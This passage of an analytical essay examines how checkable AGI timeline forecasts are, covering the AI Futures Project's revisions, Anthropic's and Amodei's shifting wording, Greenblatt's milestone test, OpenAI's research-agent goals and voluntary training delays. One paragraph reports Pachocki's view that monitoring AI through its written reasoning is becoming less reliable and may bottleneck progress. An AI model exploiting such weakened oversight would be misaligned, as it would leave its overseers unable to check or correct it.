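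Another complaint is that the title gives 2027 while the team's medians are later, so the team can claim credit if AGI comes in 2027 and point to the medians if it doesn't. The team disclosed this difference in the launch post, and Lifland's 2031 forecast was public. But the scenario's front page didn't mention the difference until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians were "somewhat longer".

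The way the team wrote the scenario is another reason to expect it to run fast. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next. Suppose a path to AGI has ten steps, each of which most likely takes two months but takes three on average, because a step can run many months late but can't finish more than two months early. A story that gives every step its most likely length reaches AGI in 20 months, but for a typical distribution of that shape, the most likely total is about 29. So even a story built entirely from likely steps can be faster than the most likely outcome, and the team's claim that 2027 was their single most likely year has to rest on their forecasts, not on how plausible the story is.

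The milestones changed too. In April 2025 Lifland forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, and in January 2026 he forecast an Automated Coder in early 2032. The Automated Coder is the easier milestone, so his forecast moved later by more than the difference between those dates. A team member explained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's January post that the project switched because it thought the easier milestone was more appropriate to forecast.

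In November the headline milestone changed again, this time to something harder, and anyone who expects automated researchers in 2027 must also expect automated coding by then. So the switches did not consistently make the forecasts look better. The better defence is that the project kept a continuous series of median AGI forecasts under one definition, so readers can ignore the changes in headline milestone.

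The indicators are harder to defend. The main one was time horizons in April, coding uplift in August and METR's estimate of the pace in November. Research taste supplied one of the main projections in November, but in August Brendan Halstead, who was third author on that month's update, had listed it among the things the team was not tracking. Each choice had a respectable reason, but if the forecasters can choose a new main indicator every quarter, they can't easily say in advance which reading of it would make them give up a short timeline, and they don't say so in any of the updates.

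The project's August post warns that the forecasters may have leaned toward their existing views when choosing the model's inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had looked at the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs.

### Forecasts on condition that nobody slows down

In August the project also changed what its dates mean. The team now gives dates for a scenario in which AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Before then, the team's supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some team members were assuming there would be none. Part of any difference between the forecasts from before and after August may therefore come from the change in definition.

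For a government deciding whether to intervene, the conditional forecast is the useful one, because it describes what the government would be intervening in. It is harder to use as a test. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent it. The chance that the year ends without one is

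0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

In slightly more than half of those cases, the forecast was never tested and can no longer be checked. Critics can object to that, but they can't show that the forecaster was wrong.

The AI Futures Project is also campaigning for the event that would void its forecast. The November post calls for an urgent pause or for companies to "pace" their development, followed by an international agreement. There is nothing dishonest in this, but the team has left what counts as a "substantial deliberate slowdown" for later judgement, and there will be many borderline cases. For example, a company might hold a model back for three months of safety tests, or a government might limit the size of training runs at one firm. The team could settle most of these cases now by naming the shortest delay that would void a date and promising to extend the deadline by the length of any shorter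 delay.

### Common ground with the sceptics

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier inventions did. That November, they and three of the scenario's authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that much of their disagreement is about the period around when AI automates AI research. The scenario's authors expect continuous progress that accelerates rapidly then, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the ordinary year-on-year improvement to continue.

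Steady progress before that point, such as a benchmark rising on schedule, is therefore poor evidence for either side. How the pace changes once AI does most of the research would distinguish them. METR's estimate is early evidence of this kind, though an acceleration that stopped at two or three times the old speed would be consistent with both views.

Kapoor and his co-authors also described a future that would support the sceptics. In it, AI systems keep failing at routine tasks through at least 2029 because rare errors are so hard to remove. They remain unfit for settings that demand high reliability, even as AI becomes about as important economically as the internet. When this was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030, so he would have given roughly even odds to a decade that ended without AGI, and such an outcome would be only mild evidence against his view. It would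 be much stronger evidence against the forecast he and his colleagues made a year later, which gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028.

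## Dates given by the leaders of AI companies

The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities and explains each revision. Company leaders mostly mention their dates in essays, interviews and letters to governments, and whether a missed date counts against them can depend on a single verb. Amodei and Anthropic have described when powerful AI will arrive in at least six ways since October 2024.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

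| Date | Statement | Wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer | almost nothing |
| March 2025 | submission to the White House | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | almost nothing |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | no powerful AI by mid-2027 |
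| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out" | almost nothing |
| February 2026 | Amodei's interview with Patel | a 50/50 hunch of one to three years | no powerful AI by early 2029, but only weakly |
| June 2026 | Amodei's essay | likely if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | scaling laws hold until mid-2028 without producing it |

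Waiting until 2026 can't refute a claim that something "could" happen by then, because the claim was true if the event ever had a reasonable chance. "We expect" commits Anthropic to much more. The company's blog post credited that phrase to Amodei's 2024 essay, which doesn't contain it, as Greenblatt pointed out in his Redwood Research post. But Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the view in the blog post, so the phrase wasn't just the post writer's mistake.

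The submission to the White House hedged the date but also said without qualification that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Greenblatt took this to mean perhaps an 80% chance of this happening before January 2029. The sentence sets a deadline and says "will" rather than "could", so it is easier to score than most of the statements in the table.

In January 2026, Amodei returned to the cautious version, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. A month later, he told Patel about his 50/50 hunch and remembered the 2024 essay as firmer than it was: "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027."

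These changes may hide a shift to a longer timeline. Eleven months after the blog post, Amodei gave even odds to powerful AI arriving in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", which puts his median between early 2028 and early 2029. If the post meant even odds by early 2027, his median moved one to two years later. If the submission was closer to his real view, and he only ever gave early 2027 about a 25% chance, his forecast may not have moved at all. He told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which fits either reading, so readers can't tell whether he changed his mind.

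In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. He had made a stronger version of this claim in January, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that if exponential progress continued, which he called "not certain", AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

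His forecast commits him to more than most of the others do, even though its "if" can look like an excuse prepared in advance. If the scaling laws hold until mid-2028 and powerful AI still hasn't arrived, he can't blame a lack of scaling. He would have to doubt that scaling produces such abilities on anything like his schedule, which is a reason to abandon a short timeline and not just lengthen it. If the laws fail first, he loses his reason for the date, but he didn't describe what a failure would look like. His colleague Jared Kaplan usually suspects a faulty training run before he suspects the laws, so Anthropic would find it awkward to declare them broken to save a forecast.

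### What Amodei thinks could prove him wrong

Amodei is 90% confident that powerful AI will arrive within ten years. He told Patel that about half of the remaining 10% is for upheaval, such as internal turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy its chip factories. The other half is for difficulty with tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

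He couldn't easily abuse the first excuse, a war, because everyone would know whether it had happened. But these are reasons why powerful AI might take more than ten years. He also gave it a 40% chance of taking between three and ten years, and he didn't explain what would cause that likelier delay, saying only that "it's really hard to tell".

His worry about uncheckable tasks is close to what many sceptics believe. If the worry is justified, AI will master everything that can be checked but carry over only part of that skill to other tasks. His definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels. In 2026 AI did the first and a good deal of the second. A computer can check both, so AI would have done this whether or not his worry is justified, and the year's most impressive results don't settle the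 question.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle the question either. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that METR studied only how much AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is expert at everything, because AI companies may lack the data they need from other fields.

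Amodei told Patel that he already saw "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Patel asked about video editors, who spend months learning a show's audience and its host's taste. He wanted to know when he would have no preference between an AI and a human editor, each with six months on the job. Amodei guessed one to three years, which comes close to a test of his claim. Patel employs editors and can judge for himself, so there should be a clear answer for at least one uncheckable job by early 2029. Amodei didn't say what he would conclude if Patel still preferred the human editor then.

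He was more confident about software. Barring upheavals such as war, he thought AI would be doing end-to-end coding in one or two years, so by February 2028 at the latest. Missing that date should count against his views more than missing the date for powerful AI, because he allowed much less chance of being wrong.

### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt's November 2025 post remains the most detailed attempt to make Anthropic's forecast checkable. He required AI to be able to automate AI research, remote science and remote white-collar jobs, though it wouldn't have to do all three at once, since there might not be enough chips. But he inferred from Amodei's description that there would be enough chips to do perhaps a quarter or more of America's remote white-collar work. In AI research, it would have to make progress at least about as fast as human researchers.

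The forecast clearly fails only if AI has none of these abilities by July 2027. If Anthropic had automated its own research by then but its AI couldn't replace an accountant, the forecast would have neither succeeded nor clearly failed. Such a result is a real possibility, since Lifland and colleagues now expect automated AI research during 2027.

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far above the trend. METR's data pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, but for Anthropic's forecast to come true, AI would have to be doing all research engineering by then. He expected further delays because METR compares AI with good engineers rather than the best ones, and AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. The last few skills needed for full automation might also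 be the hardest to train. Even if AI automated engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027.

He considered several replies:

- AI might speed up its own development. He thought this would come too late, because even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster.
- Time horizons might start growing faster than exponentially. They would have to do so very strongly within the next two doublings.
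- A breakthrough might arrive. He thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come about once a decade.

He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, and now it was decent at many kinds of it, so another 18 months might be enough. Partly for this reason, he thought there was some chance that engineers would be working more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

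### The 2026 milestones

Greenblatt took his milestones for 2026 from his compressed version of the *AI 2027* timeline, in which powerful AI arrives in March 2027. By his definition, AI speeds up engineers 2x when it is worth as much to the company as having every research engineer think, type and talk twice as fast. To check task lengths, he suggested halving METR's 50% time horizons, because he guessed that a company's own engineering tasks would be harder for AI than METR's.

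| Date | Engineers' speed | Tasks AI usually completes | METR's horizon, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | one day | about 6 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks | at least 8 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | 5x | many months | about 20 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | | not reached at the start of the month |

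AI narrowly missed the March milestone for task length and then fell far behind. The June milestone was two weeks of work, or 80 hours, and GPT-6 Astra had reached only a quarter of that in September. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach the June milestone in about April 2027, ten months late.

OpenAI's records suggest a longer delay. OpenAI reported in September that people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed for researchers. Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have done fewer than half of them alone. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI's AI had probably not reached the March milestone by the summer.

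AI was ahead of the timeline on one kind of work. Greenblatt had placed massive software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, in October or November 2026 on the timeline. By March, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely on its own, and Greenblatt had run agents that did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large projects. He described this in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The code was poor, and the results matched existing software in some respects but not others. An agent can do this work because it can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the tests pass.

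The figures for engineers' speed are harder to interpret, because Anthropic's staff reported gains ahead of the timeline while most outside estimates were behind it. Greenblatt had guessed that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress about 70% faster. METR's November finding implies that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about that much. If Greenblatt's guess is right, this suggests that Anthropic's engineers were working about ten times as fast, or twice the September milestone.

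That answer depends on a rough guess and a disputed measurement. Some of the speed-up could have come from research work other than engineering, and Tadepalli argues that some probably came from more computing power for experiments. Still, Anthropic may have been close to the timeline on speed but ten months behind it on task length. Greenblatt had assumed that speed and task length would rise together, with engineers reaching a 5x speed-up only once AI could do jobs lasting many months.

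### Who should have changed their forecasts

Greenblatt also wrote down how he and Anthropic should respond to each outcome.

| How 2026 went | Greenblatt's timeline | Anthropic's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| On the fast timeline through June | much shorter | unchanged, with somewhat more confidence |
| Faster than he expected, slower than the fast timeline | shorter | longer, depending on the details |
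| As he expected | slightly longer | longer, with an admission of error and more weight on trends |
| Slower than he expected | longer, with a higher chance of no powerful AI any time soon | longer still |

The second row fits best. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours, two and a half times what Greenblatt had expected for the end of the year, but AI did not reach the task lengths set for June and September.

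Greenblatt followed his plan in the spring, raising his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to perhaps 26%. He said he had been wrong to expect time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, because they turned out to be about 20 times as long. Horizons on those tasks had also begun to grow faster than exponentially somewhat earlier than he had expected. He kept his median for parity in AI research as late as early 2031, partly because AI's taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than its other skills. Parity is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

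Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Amodei can fairly reply that he never agreed to Greenblatt's milestones, and that his date depended most on AI speeding up its own development, which has happened. In February he guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months before, and he correctly predicted that the effect would keep growing. This is a good reason to keep a short timeline, but it isn't enough to support early 2027. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor without people.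 For powerful AI to arrive on the original date, it would have to gain that ability and extend it to most other fields within a few months.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it within a year. In November 2025 Greenblatt thought the first prediction had failed, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers.

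They disagree partly about whose code counts. Amodei's original sentence didn't specify, and a listener would naturally have taken it to mean code in general. By that reading he was wrong. At Anthropic, the answer depends on which kinds of code are included. Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing most of the code that staff committed to shared projects, and a larger share of the scripts they used only once. The company's figure for May 2026 was "more than 80%" of the code added to its codebase, which would be an odd way to describe the share if it had already passed 90% by September 2025.

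Amodei also said that people had misunderstood the prediction, because writing 90% of the lines is "a very weak criterion". He described progressively harder ones: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of a software engineer's whole job, then does all of the job as it exists today, and finally companies need 90% fewer engineers. Patel made a similar point about compilers, which have long produced the code that computers run but have not put programmers out of work.

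So all three men think this measure is weak evidence of how much AI helps, and the prediction shouldn't have changed anyone's AGI forecast much, whether or not it came true. Its failure is better evidence of how Amodei judges his own predictions. He narrowed it to places where it had come true, and explained how weak it was only after the deadline.

Earlier, in 2023, he had told Patel that in three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel later agreed that this had come true but felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could automate much of white-collar work.

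### OpenAI's intern and researcher

When Jakub Pachocki introduced OpenAI's two goals in October 2025, he warned that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", referring to the dates, but added that the company was planning around them. The dates are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI believed than a slogan would be. But he gave no probability, so nobody can tell how surprised OpenAI would be to miss them.

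OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It reported in the same post that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of a human researcher, and that researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

Neither figure proves much. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would let them run more experiments even without agents. The evidence that agents needed frequent help doesn't count against the claim, since interns need help too. The claim is believable by OpenAI's definition, which covers well-defined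 tasks of up to a few days. But the definition includes no success rate, so an agent could qualify whether it finishes one in five multi-day tasks or four in five.

OpenAI has kept March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher and reports "strong progress". It describes this system as working under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes a system that sets its own research questions and needs less human input. An AI could meet the first description years before the second. OpenAI could resolve this ambiguity by specifying, well before the deadline, a success rate and the decisions the system must make alone.

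Kahn also reports an essay in which Pachocki expects general progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Researchers monitor AI partly by reading its written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki hopes that companies will often slow down voluntarily. He wrote this 18 months before the 2028 deadline, so OpenAI could fairly cite it after a miss, but he didn't estimate how long the delay might be.

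### What a voluntary delay does to the test

At the end of November 2026, newspapers reported that Anthropic had paused its next model. The company was delaying the training of a new model by at least six weeks, Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It was not holding back a finished one. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development as a whole would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that he wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

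Anthropic can still make progress during six weeks without a training run, because its researchers and chips can do other work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, in the training and experiments OpenAI tracked. But its researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

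As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept this up throughout, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly small. Anthropic's forecast is easier to judge, however, because a delay this short would change the dates so little.

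Anthropic forecast that powerful AI systems would emerge, without saying that it would build them, so a delay at one company would do little to excuse a missed forecast. A generous judge could extend Greenblatt's deadline by the full six weeks, to the middle of August 2027. If AI still obviously had none of the three abilities then, the delay would not explain why.

A larger slowdown would affect the early-2027 deadline more. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much better model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that if this began in January 2027, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, which would justify moving the deadline to about the end of 2027. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. If governments and companies achieved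 that delay, nobody could fairly score the early-2027 prediction. Anthropic could keep the prediction testable by publishing the date it would expect without any slowdown and updating that date as it learns more.

### Commercial incentives and credit for naming a date

AI companies can profit when people believe in short timelines. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe it will soon automate most office work, and researchers may want to join before that happens. In the same month that Anthropic raised a record $81 billion by selling shares, it told investors that it might imminently reach dramatic acceleration. Amodei told Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

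There is some evidence that the leaders' dates are too early. When Greenblatt wrote his post, he knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark with timelines as short as the company's official one, though he thought many employees' timelines were only somewhat longer. Todd also found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. But founders may have started their companies because they expected fast progress, so their optimism could be sincere even if it also benefits them.

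Incentives can also push a company to understate its progress. In August Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 is part of the trigger in Anthropic's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the company might already have passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. If Anthropic had only wanted to seem close to AGI, it would have reported a factor of 2.

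The announcement of the delay is also hard to explain simply as hype. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market next opened. Investors may have been relieved that the delay was short, or may have taken it as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, but it suggests that a little caution didn't put shareholders off.

The best reply to the charge of hype is that Anthropic took a risk by naming a date. Greenblatt thought in November 2025 that Anthropic deserved some credit for making an official AGI forecast, and as far as he knew, no other AI company had one. If critics punish only the companies that give dates, other companies will learn to keep their forecasts vague.

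Anthropic deserves credit for writing "we expect", because such a prediction could turn out to be wrong, but much less for writing "could". Greenblatt said he would keep more trust in people who also made intermediate predictions and admitted when these failed. Anthropic still has time to do this before July 2027, for example by stating how much of its own research it expects Claude to be doing without help by April.
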